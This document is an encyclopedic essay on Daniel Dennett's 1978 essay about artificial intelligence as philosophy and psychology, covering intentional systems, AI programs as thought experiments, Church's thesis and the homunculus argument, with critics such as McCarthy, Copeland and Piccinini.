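# Daniel Dennett's "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology"

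## Artificial intelligence and the philosophy of mind in the 1970s

"Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology" is a 1978 essay by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) about what philosophers could learn from artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to write computer programs that do things people need intelligence to do. Dennett's first main claim is that an AI program is a kind of thought experiment in which the computer prevents the experimenter from cheating. His second is that AI had shown, at least in simple cases, how a mind could use internal representations (images, ideas, stored sentences, or anything else inside it that stands for something) without an inner reader who already understands them.

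Dennett was then in his mid-thirties and taught at Tufts University. He had made his name with *Content and Consciousness* (1969), a theory of mind that grew out of his doctoral work at Oxford under Gilbert Ryle. The seventeen essays in his *Brainstorms* (1978, paperback 1981) revise and extend that theory, and the essay on AI is chapter 7, pages 109 to 126. He wrote it for other philosophers of mind. He thought they had been interested in computers since the machines first appeared, but had mostly asked what was possible in principle and had avoided actual programs. So he offered them "a sort of travel guide". He warned that amateur travellers report wonders that don't exist and miss the real novelties. Dennett counted himself an amateur, admitted he had wasted time on chimaeras, and advised readers to take other maps along and "listen critically to the natives".

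AI researchers had already heard much of the paper. Dennett gave drafts as talks at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main centres of AI research, at a conference on AI and philosophy in New Paltz, New York, in March 1977, and at half a dozen other places over the following year. Margaret Boden, whose *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977) he recommended as an introduction to the field, advised him on an early draft. He reports in the book's introduction that some enemies of AI thought the paper glorified the field in an unseemly way, while some AI researchers thought it was an unsympathetic attack. He concludes that it "probably strikes the right balance". That doesn't quite follow, since an author can annoy two camps by being wrong about both, but neither camp took the paper as propaganda for its own side.

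In the acknowledgements to *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett describes "Artificial Intelligence as Philosophy and as Psychology" as a reprint from a collection edited by Martin Ringle, which he dates to 1978. But Ringle's *Philosophical Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence*, published by Humanities Press in the United States and Harvester Press in Britain, is dated 1979, so by the printed dates the reprint preceded the original. Reference works have disagreed on the date of Ringle's volume, which the philosopher David Chalmers's online bibliography of the philosophy of mind gives as 1978. The essay soon appeared in teaching materials. *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, Rapaport's (1986) outline of an undergraduate course, lists it first among the background readings for the instructor.

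### Behaviourism and functionalism

For much of the twentieth century many psychologists, above all in the United States, were behaviourists. John Watson and later B. F. Skinner held that a science of psychology should study stimuli, responses and the history of rewards that connects them, without appealing to thoughts and images inside the head. The philosophers Ryle and Norman Malcolm reached a related view by examining ordinary language. On Ryle's account, someone who says that Mary expects rain is describing what she is disposed to do, such as take an umbrella, not a hidden episode in her mind. Dennett lists these four as the exceptions to a general agreement that psychology needs internal representations.

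By the 1970s behaviourism had lost influence, largely because of the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1959 review of Skinner's book on language. Chomsky argued that "stimulus" and "response" mean something definite when a pigeon pecks a key in a laboratory, but almost nothing when a person makes a remark. He also pointed out that, on Skinner's account of threats, nobody would respond properly to "your money or your life" without a past history of being killed. In the AI essay, Dennett says briefly that stimuli and responses had proved to be the wrong units from which to build a psychology. Two other chapters of *Brainstorms* discuss what the behaviourists got right. But he partly shared the optimism about what was replacing behaviourism, an alliance of cognitive psychology, linguistics and AI that had begun to be called cognitive science.

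Philosophers needed a replacement too, and Dennett tells the story as a series of retreats from a claim that was too strong. The starting point was the type identity theory, on which every kind of mental state is a kind of physical state. For any mental predicate M there is a physical predicate P such that, for every x,

x is M if and only if x is P.

If each type of mental event were a type of physical event, thinking about baseball, for example, would be having certain neurons in a certain electrochemical condition. Dennett accepted that each mental event is some physical event, but found this general formula "utterly unlikely", and used clocks to explain why. A grandfather clock, a digital watch and a sundial can all register ten in the morning, but they have in common a function that no predicate of physics or chemistry picks out.

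Functionalism applies this lesson to minds. It holds that what makes a state a pain or a belief is what it does (what causes it, which other states it leads to, and what behaviour results), not what it is made of. The version Dennett discusses uses Alan Turing's vocabulary. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that follows a fixed table, with each step depending only on its current state and the symbol in front of it. On this version of functionalism, two creatures both believe that snow is white if each realises some Turing machine in a given logical state, roughly as two computers of different makes can be at the same point in the same program. A philosopher who found this view attractive had reason to care about AI, because if having a mind is something like running a program, then people who write programs are trying out designs for minds.

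Dennett thought that even this asked for too much. People differ in their genes and their upbringing, and there is no more reason to expect two believers to share a program than to expect them to share a brain chemistry. His own proposal was weaker again:

x believes that snow is white if and only if x can be predictively attributed the belief that snow is white.

Dennett concedes that this looks blatantly circular, like defining a horse as any animal to which the word "horse" truly applies. His defence is that talk of Turing machines is in the same position. Two devices in the same logical state need only have in common that some way of describing devices predicts what both will do and puts both in that state. Nobody reduces such descriptions to something more basic; people lay down rules for applying them and show that they predict. Dennett wants a comparable set of rules for beliefs and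 desires, and he admits that his are "woefully informal" next to Turing's.

### Intentional systems

The rules come from an idea that Dennett had published in 1971 and reprinted as the first chapter of *Brainstorms*. An intentional system is anything whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. ("Intentional" is a technical term here. It has to do with the way a belief or a hope is about something, and not with doing things on purpose.)

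Dennett explains the intentional stance with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could in theory work from the physics, following the electrical energy through the circuits until the machine prints a move. Dennett calls this the physical stance, and the labour would be "herculean". The player could instead take the design stance, working from the program and assuming that every part does its job. People also use this stance to predict that a typewriter bell will ring near the margin. By 1971, Dennett wrote, the best chess programs had become too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. That leaves the intentional stance, which people use on each other. The player works out the most rational move given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules) and its information about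 the board, and expects the computer to make that move.

Predictions of this kind are fragile because they fail if the program is badly designed, if the opponent has misjudged what information the program has, or if no single move is best. They still came true often enough to be useful, which Dennett took as a measure of how good programmers had become.

Little is required to be an intentional system, which matters a great deal for the AI essay. Dennett says that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it, so the chess computer qualifies without anyone first settling whether it really thinks. A critic could fairly object that this standard attributes belief too easily, and that a useful way of talking about a machine is not yet a fact about the machine. Dennett concedes little in reply, because he doubts the ordinary notion of belief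 for people as well. He imagines a society whose members speak of having "fatigues" in their legs or their spirit, and who wonder whether the same fatigue can go away and return. They really do get tired, but a physiologist who went looking for the fatigues would be making a mistake. Dennett thinks the same is true of beliefs and pains as people ordinarily conceive them.

Some AI researchers were also moving toward similar ideas. John McCarthy, who had given the field its name, contributed a paper to the Ringle volume. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that it is sometimes correct to credit a machine with beliefs and wants, and sometimes necessary to do so to express what one knows about its state. *Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (1978), a prospectus of May 1978 in McCarthy's computer files, describes a study group planned for 1979–80 at a research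 centre for the behavioural sciences. It cites Dennett's intentional systems and lists him as a participant.

### Frames and scripts

Much AI research in the mid-1970s addressed the problem of everyday knowledge. People rely on a great deal of background knowledge to understand a short story or a half-glimpsed room, and a program without it can make almost no sense of either. Two proposals from the period illustrate what researchers meant by a data structure, an organised body of stored information that a program's procedures can use directly.

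Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out the idea of frames in "A Framework for Representing Knowledge", a laboratory memo of 1974. A frame is a data structure for a familiar kind of situation. It has slots for the things usually found there, and each slot has a default filling that stays in place until more definite information replaces it. A frame for a living room has slots for walls, a ceiling and windows, so a program that "enters" the room starts with a default description and only has to correct it. The frame for a child's birthday party has slots for games, a cake, party clothes and a present. Minsky used a story from Eugene Charniak to show how frames help a program understand a text. Jane gets an invitation to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy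 bank, and it makes no sound. Any child can tell that the kite is to be a present and that Jane can't afford it, though the story contains neither fact. The party frame supplies the first, because it has a slot for a present that the guest must buy and the host must like, and general knowledge about money and piggy banks supplies the second.

Roger Schank of Yale University, working with the psychologist Robert Abelson, proposed something similar for sequences of events. A script lists the roles, props and scenes of a routine activity in their usual order. The restaurant script has a customer, a waiter and a cook, a menu and a bill, and scenes for entering, ordering, eating and leaving. If a story says that John went to a restaurant, ordered a hamburger, left a large tip and went home, a program with the script can answer that he ate the hamburger, although no sentence mentions eating. It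 matches the ordering and the tip to their places in the script and fills in the steps between. The script also has a branch for the customer who gets a bad meal and walks out without paying. Schank's group built a program called SAM based on this idea. Rapaport, who taught SAM to his students, put "understands" in quotation marks when he described what it did with stories.

Dennett says little about these proposals in his essay. His main example of a program is SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's simulated robot that moves blocks in response to typed English. He doesn't mention Schank, and he mentions Minsky's frames only in two endnotes and the last paragraph, where he calls the papers influential and their philosophical speculations "relatively unsophisticated". His argument about representations concerns data structures in general and doesn't depend on the details of any one scheme, which probably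 helped it outlast the schemes. Because the argument is so general, readers in 1978 also had to take partly on trust that his description fitted what AI researchers were building.

### The debate at Tufts

Schank does appear in a later piece by Dennett, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a reply to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's criticisms of AI. It describes a panel on the foundations and prospects of AI that the Society for Philosophy and Psychology held at Tufts in March 1978, a month after Dennett signed the preface to *Brainstorms*. Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the field, and Schank and Winograd defended it. Dennett was a partisan recalling the event ten years later, and he tells the story with relish (he calls it a "tag-team rhetorical wrestling match"), so his summaries of what Chomsky said need some caution.

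The critics attacked Schank's way of representing the "higgledy-piggledy collection of trivia" that people rely on to understand ordinary talk. According to Dennett, they began by arguing that the whole enterprise rested on a conceptual error, but Chomsky had changed his position by the end. He conceded that people might understand conversation by means of hundreds or thousands of interacting "jerry-built gizmos", but thought this would be a shame because psychology would then not be interesting. He saw two interesting possibilities. Psychology might be like physics, with a few deep laws from which the rest follows, or it might have no laws, in which case the way to study people would be the novelist's, and he would rather read Jane Austen than Roger Schank.

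Minsky, Chomsky's colleague at MIT, said at the end of the discussion that only a humanities professor at MIT could overlook the third interesting possibility, that "psychology could turn out to be like engineering".

If Dennett reports the exchange accurately, the concession was large, because whether the mind is a collection of gizmos is a question about how people work, and a theorist's disappointment at the answer is no evidence against it. Dennett sided with Minsky. He argued that the mind is a product of natural selection, which keeps whatever works, so we should expect it to contain shortcuts and crude fixes as well as a few elegant solutions. He called this view the mind as gadget and placed it between the mind as crystal and the mind as chaos. He also thought it explained why so many philosophers found AI distasteful. They traditionally reason from general principles about what a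 mind must be like, which is a poor way to learn about a gadget, since that requires proposing a detailed design and seeing whether it runs.

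## The essay's account of AI as thought experiment, 1978–79

### Top-down psychology

In the 1978 essay, Dennett likewise describes AI as proposing a detailed design and seeing whether it runs. He begins with a joke at the field's expense. To a tough-minded experimental psychologist, he writes, AI looks just like philosophy, with the same sweeping claims and the same indifference to hard-won data, except that the AI worker pulls the armchair up to a console. Dennett thinks this is largely true and not much of a criticism.

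Dennett's reason is that psychology is very hard to do any other way. A psychologist who wants to connect thought and perception to the physiology of the brain can work bottom-up, choosing a basic unit, such as a reflex or a nerve impulse, and building up from it to the complicated things people do. Or the psychologist can work top-down, breaking a whole ability into simpler and simpler ones until the pieces are familiar to a biologist. Dennett thought the bottom-up strategy had got stuck twice, once with the behaviourists' stimuli and responses and once with the neurophysiologists' nerve impulses. Nerve impulses are good units, but there are too many neurons, and their interactions become too complex to follow as researchers move inward from the nerves that carry signals in and out. He adds, without arguing for it, that working from the bottom up hadn't done much for early chemistry or biology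 either. He also accepts the common view that researchers should work in both directions at once. His case against the bottom-up strategy is therefore a judgement about how research was going in the 1970s, and it doesn't rule out the strategy doing better later.

Nobody could find out how the nervous system does something just by looking, so Dennett recommends an easier question first:

How could any system (with features A, B, C, …) possibly accomplish X?

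This is an engineer's question, and any design that accomplishes X answers it. How empirical it is depends on what fills the blanks. Someone who asks how a network of neurons with certain physical features could make the colour discriminations that people make ties the answer to facts about nerves and human vision. Dennett also asks how memory could be organised so that people can easily say whether they have ever ridden an antelope but struggle to say what they had for breakfast last Tuesday. This question includes a fact about human performance but leaves out the neurons. Asking how any finite system could learn a natural language puts almost no constraint on the system, and Kant's question, how anything at all could experience or know anything, puts none. The more constraints a question contains, the more someone answering it has to claim psychological reality for their model, meaning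 that its parts match what happens in a real mind.

AI researchers can work anywhere on this scale. Those at Carnegie Mellon tried to match experimental data on human performance closely, but many elsewhere didn't. Dennett thinks AI is best understood as belonging at Kant's end, with epistemology, which asks how knowledge is possible. An answer at that end can still teach us something about people, because any constraint on all possible minds also applies to human minds. He says a good psychology of Martians would be useful for the same reason, however unlike us they were.

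AI differs from philosophy in its method. The researcher designs a particular system that does the job, or seems to, and then asks which of its features any such system would need. Dennett had tried this himself in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), chapter 5 of *Brainstorms*. Many AI programs work by generate-and-test, with one part producing candidate solutions and another accepting or rejecting them by stored criteria. Dennett argues that all genuine learning must involve something similar. To learn is to acquire a new design, and the information that picks out that design has to come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the programmer did the designing. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, the system was going to change in that way all along. In the remaining cases something arbitrary makes a difference, either a random event inside the system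 or a chance input from outside. A system can do better than chance with arbitrary material only if it already has some basis for rejecting most of it. Dennett calls the argument "as intuitive as it is sketchy". Much of its generality comes from stretching the term "generate-and-test", which by the end covers almost anything that responds selectively to accidents.

### Four dangers, and what a working program proves

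Dennett lists four ways in which designing systems can go wrong, and uses examples from established psychology to show that they are not confined to AI. A designer may give a component miraculous powers, such as processing more information than its time and material allow, or being cleverer than the whole system it belongs to. Critics had accused Freud of this in his account of the ego, and the psychologist J. J. Gibson in his account of the "tuning forks" that supposedly respond to the constant features of a changing scene. A designer may also mistake something that one solution needs for something that every solution needs. Claiming that brains use LISP, a programming language popular in AI, would be an obvious case. Behaviourists were accused of a similar mistake in generalising from pigeons to people.

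Another danger is designing a part, such as a sentence parser, so that it can never work with the rest of a creature. Dennett mentions Chomsky's early theory of grammar, which was so driven by syntax that it was hard to see how it could combine with meaning to produce purposeful speech. Finally, a designer may build a system that handles a tiny piece of its natural task, with no plausible way to extend it to the rest. Some models of how people memorise nonsense syllables had this problem.

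Dennett thinks one of AI's great strengths is that when a program falls into one of these traps, someone can usually demonstrate it quite conclusively. He is plainly right about miraculous components, because a program that depends on one won't run. His claim is less convincing for the other traps. A program's success on a small task gives little sign of how it will do on a larger one until somebody tries it, and running a program, however many times, can't show that every other design would need a particular feature.

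A working program establishes that its design is enough for the job. In a footnote to *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, Dennett criticises the habit of treating successful programs as confirmed theories. He accepts the minimal claim that such a program proves a mechanism could, in principle, have the capacity in question, which leaves open how brains do it. He also values failures. AI research often gets a negative result, he says, and learning that a plausible scheme can't produce the behaviour is important progress, even if it doesn't result in "a mind-boggling robot". He slightly overstates what a failure shows, because a program can also fail when the programmer has carried out a good scheme badly. Telling a bad scheme from a badly executed one requires an argument about the scheme itself.

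### Skin-deep psychological reality

Dennett thinks a computer's hierarchy of parts could in principle mirror the brain's, down to something like neurons, though AI researchers are not necessarily aiming for this. Computers are digital and some parts of the nervous system seem not to be, but a digital machine can simulate a continuous one as finely as anyone likes. The two could therefore match at a higher level even if the computer's lowest level looks nothing like biology.

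Every model has parts that nobody should compare with nature. Dennett's example is the orrery, an eighteenth-century clockwork model of the solar system. Its brass globes represent the planets, but its gears and the reflections of one globe in another represent nothing in the sky. A model therefore needs a commentary explaining which features count. For the AI programs of the 1970s, the commentary covered very few features. The programs modelled high-level processes such as learning a concept or revising a goal. A handful of these steps might take millions of basic computer events, and nobody thought those events corresponded to anything in a person, so Dennett describes the psychological reality of AI programs as usually "only skin deep".

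Outsiders miss this because some programs seem so lifelike. In the conversation Dennett quotes, a user asks SHRDLU why it moved a green pyramid. The program answers that it did so to clear off a red cube, and that it cleared off the cube to put it on a large green one. Asked why it did that, it replies, "Because you asked me to." This sounds like something a person would say, but Winograd had stored the whole sentence for the program to print at such moments. A child who gave that answer could on another occasion reply "because your assistant told me to" or "because I felt like it", but SHRDLU couldn't, and it had no knowledge of the difference between a request and an order.

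Winograd hadn't hidden any of this, and Dennett says that anyone who feels cheated hasn't read Winograd's paper. The program had to print something, and a natural sentence was as easy to store as "REASON: PRIOR COMMAND TO DO THAT". Winograd also used natural replies to show clearly that the program had analysed its input correctly, including what each "it" and "that" referred to. Canned replies are also fun, especially when they fool outsiders. Dennett says outsiders should be no more impressed by them than by the teeth painted on a Second World War fighter plane.

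ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's computer "psychotherapist", relies almost entirely on canned responses. It uses grammatical landmarks in what the user types to produce a sympathetic reply. Weizenbaum wrote it partly to show how readily people credit a program with understanding. Dennett suggests that if ELIZA models anything, it models a patient with Wernicke's aphasia, a language disorder in which someone can talk fluently and even appropriately with little comprehension.

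Dennett thinks SHRDLU is different because there is a real achievement behind the tricks. Winograd had explored what any system needs if it is to take instructions in a natural language, make plans, change its world, and keep track of the changes it has made or is considering. He had also offered partial solutions. SHRDLU was slow and had nothing like a human understanding of its few words, but Dennett considers this irrelevant to what Winograd had found out.

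### Thought experiments with a computer

Dennett argues that people who judge SHRDLU by its performance misunderstand what kind of thing it is. He calls AI programs "thought-experiments prosthetically regulated by computers". They address whether a certain sort of design could produce, for example, recognition or inference, which a person could in principle settle by thinking. Dennett compares running the program to dropping cannonballs off the Leaning Tower of Pisa, a superfluous demonstration for anyone who has understood the argument. He therefore calls the hardware "almost gratuitous", and says that computers are unnecessary to AI only in the sense that blackboard diagrams are unnecessary to teaching geometry. Some AI researchers had begun to call their field "experimental epistemology". Dennett thought the phrase should make a philosopher's blood boil, and proposed "thought-experimental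 epistemology" instead.

In practice the computer matters a great deal, because it is very hard to keep wishful thinking out of a thought experiment. A philosopher can write that the mind retrieves the relevant memory without explaining how, but a programmer has to specify how the program finds that memory among all the others, and the search takes time and storage. Dennett quotes the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn on the need for "a technical language with which to discipline one's imagination".

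Dennett thinks the same discipline can cripple the imagination. Some people are so steeped in bridge that they see their whole lives as a series of finesses and end plays, and programming languages seem to him to have a similar effect on fluent programmers. He gives no examples but refers readers to Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* for the evidence.

The speed of computers also changed what theorists found believable. Dennett reproduces three flow charts from *Artificial Paranoia* (1975), in which Kenneth Colby describes a program that simulates a paranoid patient in conversation. The program checks whether the conversation has touched on its delusions. If it has, the program may express the next delusion or switch into a mode of distrust. Otherwise it replies normally. This was obviously a vast oversimplification of paranoia, and Dennett thinks even Colby could see that.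 But he suggests that if there had never been any computers, people would have immediately dismissed the charts as a Rube Goldberg machine, too slow and clumsy to be part of a mind, because thought is so quick. A computer gets through all of those steps and many more almost instantly. Dennett compares the effect to time-lapse films of plants growing, and allows that the grace of a program at full speed may be an illusion. Even so, theorists could now take seriously the idea that a mental event that seems to have no parts when we look inward is really the product of many steps.

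The cannonball example is hard to reconcile with Dennett's claim that a program's grace in operation is "entirely undetectable via a slow analysis of the program". If that claim is right, a person who has understood every line can still learn something by running the program, so the run isn't superfluous.

### Programs as empirical experiments

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon take nearly the opposite view in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). For them, every new program is an experiment whose behaviour gives clues to the answer to a question about nature. But they admit that it isn't a typical experiment, and on this point they are closer to Dennett than their language suggests. Nobody has to build a hundred copies of a theorem-proving program to show statistically that it has too many possibilities to search, because a few runs and a look at the code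 will reveal the flaw.

Newell and Simon's main example is the hypothesis that being a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. A physical symbol system is a machine that contains symbols, combines them into larger structures, and has processes that create, change and destroy those structures. A structure designates an object if, given the structure, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Newell and Simon know of no way to prove the hypothesis by logic alone, so they support sufficiency with evidence from programs. In chess, playing legally was an achievement for the early programs, but within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs. The evidence for necessity comes from psychologists, who had recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and from programmers, who had built symbol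 systems that modelled what those people did. Newell and Simon add that no rival theory was specific enough to compete.

Much of the disagreement with Dennett about sufficiency is over words. The code and the rules of the machine determine what a program will do with a given input, just as arithmetic determines whether a large number is prime, and to that extent the question is not empirical. But often nobody can work out the answer without running the program, which is most of what Newell and Simon need. They have a stronger case when a program has to deal with the real world. SHRDLU's blocks existed only inside the computer, but a program that interprets visual scenes or human speech can fail because of what scenes and speech are actually like, and reflection on the design alone would not reveal that.

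Newell and Simon's necessity claim is about people, so it requires data about people, and "thought experiment" is the wrong name for that part of their work. Dennett partly accepts this when he places Carnegie Mellon at the empirical end of his scale. But his warning about mistaking one solution for the only solution applies here too. The lack of a detailed rival in 1976 may only mean that nobody had yet thought of one.

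Whichever label is right, the argument depends on reporting AI's results correctly, and McCarthy thought Dennett had exaggerated them. In *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981), his page-by-page notes on the book, McCarthy remarked of the essay's first page that Dennett is "often overoptimistic about what AI has actually achieved". His detailed complaints concern other chapters. He accepted that programs played good chess but thought "superb checkers" might be too strong, and he found the claim that they could conduct sophisticated conversations "definitely exaggerated", given what Dennett himself says about SHRDLU. He also did not know of any "evolving programs capable of self-improvement".

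McCarthy had no motive to belittle AI, so these corrections are credible. A program that only partly worked is weaker evidence that its design suffices. The AI essay is more careful than the passages McCarthy singles out. He also thought the details made little difference to the philosophy, because merely taking the project of intelligent machines seriously was already transforming the subject. That is generous to Dennett, but it gives up the advantage Dennett most wanted to claim for AI, that a real program exposes its author's wishful thinking.

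### Mechanism and Church's thesis

If AI considers only mechanisms, it seems to address a narrower question than Kant's. A dualist, who believes that the mind is not physical, could object that AI researchers assume from the start that her view is false. Dennett replies that AI loses nothing by this restriction. His argument, which he gives in full in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*, relies on Church's thesis, a principle from mathematical logic.

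The thesis is about effective methods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), as revised in 2023, an effective method consists of a finite number of exact instructions and produces its result in a finite number of steps. A human being must be able to carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil and without any insight or ingenuity. Long division is an example. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proposed precise mathematical replacements for this informal idea, and the replacements turned out to be equivalent. In Turing's version, the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can. Dennett's argument runs roughly as follows:

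1. A psychology that doesn't beg the question leaves no intelligence unexplained, so its most basic parts must perform tasks that require no intelligence.
2. A task that requires no intelligence is one that "any fool can do", and is therefore computable in the informal sense.
3. By Church's thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable in that sense.
4. So a machine can perform every basic task in any acceptable psychology.

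A dualist who wants something beyond mechanism must then either reject Church's thesis or leave an intelligent part unexplained. Dennett acknowledges that he assumes, but can't prove, that Church's thesis is true and that a complete psychology is possible.

The philosopher Jack Copeland objects to how writers on the mind use the Church-Turing thesis. Turing analysed the work of a human clerk who calculates by rote. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland (1997) describes as a myth the idea that Turing discovered the limits of what any machine can compute. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland names Dennett among those who overstate the result. He quotes Dennett's claim, from the introduction to *Brainstorms*, that a very simple computer can perform any task that has "a clear recipe composed of simple steps", and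 replies that this is true only if the recipe is an effective method.

To show that the difference matters, he describes an imaginary machine that works like a Turing machine but performs each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one moment, the machine can complete infinitely many steps in two moments. By running a copy of any given Turing machine and waiting, it could determine whether that machine will ever stop, which no ordinary Turing machine can do in every case. Each step is simple and the procedure is clear. It is still unknown whether the laws of physics permit any machine that can compute what a Turing machine cannot.

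The weak point in Dennett's argument is the second premise, because a process can be mindless without being something a clerk could carry out on paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Jon Doyle suggested an example. Physical systems such as molecules settle into equilibrium easily, reliably and without thought, but a machine that could use such settling as a basic step might compute things that a Turing machine can't. If the brain had parts like that, they would contain no hidden intelligence, and Church's thesis wouldn't apply to them.

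In *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, Piccinini (2007) finds that Dennett's argument works only for theories that explain behaviour by effective procedures, as a computer program does. A psychologist who credited people with a procedure beyond any Turing machine, and refused to explain how they follow it, would leave an intelligent agent unexplained. But a psychologist can also explain an ability by identifying parts, what each part does and how they are organised, without supposing that any of them follows a procedure, as physiologists do for the stomach. Piccinini points out that Fred Attneave had stated the rule against unexplained inner intelligence in 1961 without mentioning procedures or Church's thesis.

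None of this helps the dualist much, since Copeland and Piccinini are allowing for other kinds of mechanism, not for souls. Piccinini sees little reason to think that brains have access to the exotic physical resources that designs for super-Turing machines exploit. He takes more seriously the possibility that brains don't compute anything. In that case a computer might still approximate what a brain does, as it approximates the weather, but the brain would not be running a program. So Dennett may be right that AI loses nothing by confining itself to mechanisms, though considering only programs could still leave something out.

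## The homunculus argument and its critics

### Hume's Problem

The rule against leaving an intelligent part unexplained also lies behind the essay's second main claim. Having presented AI as an abstract inquiry into how intelligence is possible, Dennett asks whether it has solved any general problem, and answers with "a qualified yes". He thinks AI has "broken the back" of an argument that had troubled philosophers and psychologists for over two hundred years:

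1. Only a psychology that posits internal representations could explain the complexity of what people do.
2. Nothing is a representation in itself. It represents something only to someone, so it needs a user or interpreter outside it.
3. The interpreter must understand the representation, and must have beliefs and goals in order to make use of it. An interpreter inside the mind is therefore a homunculus, a little agent with a mind of its own.
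4. So psychology can't do without homunculi.
5. But a psychology with homunculi is circular or leads to an infinite regress, because the homunculus's mind needs the same explanation.
6. So psychology is impossible.

Suppose seeing a tree involves having an inner picture of it. The picture is no use unless something looks at it, and then we have to explain how that thing sees. Or suppose we understand a sentence by translating it into an inner message. Then we have to explain how we understand the message.

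Dennett calls this Hume's Problem, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who never stated it but, Dennett thinks, saw how serious it was. Hume's internal representations were impressions and ideas, and he refused to add an inner self that handles them. He held that the self was only a bundle of impressions and ideas, so the ideas had to "think for themselves", each bringing on the next by association.

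Dennett says that Hume's reliance on association couldn't conceivably work, but he doesn't explain why. Presumably the problem is that association determines only which idea comes next. If the idea of smoke calls up the idea of fire, the person has had two ideas in a row, but she hasn't yet concluded that there is a fire or decided to leave the building. Something has to treat the idea of fire as a reason to act, and Hume had nothing that could do this except the inner self he had rejected. Dennett's own solution also has no intelligent supervisor at the bottom, but its processes can store a representation, compare it with others, and do different things depending on the result.

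### Committees of idiots

Dennett writes that some earlier theorists may have believed Hume's Problem had a solution, but that none of them had any idea what it was until AI and data structures came along. A program's procedures use a data structure without anyone inside the computer reading it. Dennett calls data structures "clanking, functioning examples" of representations that in effect understand themselves, which the homunculus argument rules out. He explains how this works with a metaphor, and says that any talk of internal representations is bound to be largely metaphorical.

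The programmer starts with a whole intentional system, or with one of its abilities, such as playing chess or answering questions about baseball. She divides it into subsystems and treats each as an intentional system with specialised beliefs and desires, which makes it formally a homunculus. A flow chart of the program is then like the organisation chart of a committee of investigators, librarians, accountants and executives. Each box specifies a job but not how to do it. In effect, the programmer says "put a little man in there to do the job". Each box contains another flow chart of smaller and more stupid homunculi. Eventually the homunculi only have to remember whether to say yes or no when asked, and a machine can replace them. Dennett calls this discharging the homunculi.

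Dennett keeps the homunculi but denies that they lead to a regress. The regress arises only if a homunculus has all the talents the theorist brought it in to explain. If each one is more ignorant and narrow-minded than the system it belongs to, the series ends.

The homunculi still send each other messages and use representations, which looks like the first step of the regress. Dennett answers that AI researchers had gradually discovered a trade-off between the sophistication of a representation and the sophistication of its user. The pattern of stimulation on the retina at one instant is almost completely raw, so its user would have to be very sophisticated. If earlier stages have already done some of the interpreting, the user can be less sophisticated.

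Making a homunculus simpler also makes it less versatile. A simple homunculus can handle only a narrow range of messages, and these messages lack the full character of human conversation. Dennett's example is SHRDLU's canned reply, "Because you asked me to." According to the philosopher Paul Grice, people who say this mean something by it because they intend their hearers to recognise what they are trying to do. Dennett says that using a message of that kind would require too fancy a homunculus.

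### Adding six and three

The following example traces the addition of 6 and 3 all the way down to the machinery. It is not Dennett's, and he doesn't trace any particular task that far.

In binary notation each column is worth twice the column to its right, so 6 is 0110 (4 + 2) and 3 is 0011 (2 + 1). Imagine first a homunculus that can add. Inside it are four more stupid ones, each in charge of one column. Each receives a digit from each number and a carry from the column to its right, and it produces one digit of the answer and a new carry. From right to left, they do this:

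| Column | Digit of 6 | Digit of 3 | Carry in | Digit of answer | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 1001, which is 8 + 1, or 9. None of the four could have worked this out alone.

Each of these one-bit adders consists of five gates, each of which turns two yes/no inputs into one yes/no output. Two of the gates output yes if exactly one input is yes, two others if both are, and the fifth if at least one is. In an electronic circuit, a gate is a few transistors, with a high voltage for yes and a low one for no. Its operation doesn't require any understanding of numbers, so no homunculus remains at this level.

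The circuit also shows the trade-off. Unlike a written "6", which is useless without a reader who knows numerals, four voltages on the right four wires need no reader, because the wiring already determines which digits go together. But the circuit can only add small numbers.

### Doubts about data structures

Someone might object that voltages and data structures don't really represent anything, at least not as statements, paintings and maps do. Dennett replies that this objection gives up the argument's opening premise. If data structures are only pseudo-representations, then AI's modest successes suggest that psychology may not need real ones, since "internal pseudo-representations may do just as well". This reply is only as strong as those successes. A program that moves imaginary blocks shows that pseudo-representations are enough for that task, but the opening premise was about people.

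Dennett claims only that AI has revealed one way to solve simple cases of Hume's Problem. AI has the only known solution, but he warns that concluding its categories must therefore be psychologically real might mistake a feature of one design for a feature of every design. He notes that nobody had yet shown that AI's way was the only way. He does think the solution was already useful in the long dispute over mental images, which he considers largely fruitless because neither philosophers nor psychologists had known how to deal with Hume's Problem.

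McCarthy was friendly to the enterprise but disliked how Dennett described the solution. In *Comments on Brainstorms*, he calls the phrase about representations that understand themselves "mysterious". He writes that understanding is a quality of the whole system, and that the parts may not individually understand anything.

This criticism of the phrase is fair but does little to weaken the argument. Dennett himself says that one never quite gets completely self-understanding representations, unless one stands back and views all the representation in the system at once. The committee metaphor also works better without the phrase, since its point is that ignorant parts can add up to a system that isn't ignorant.

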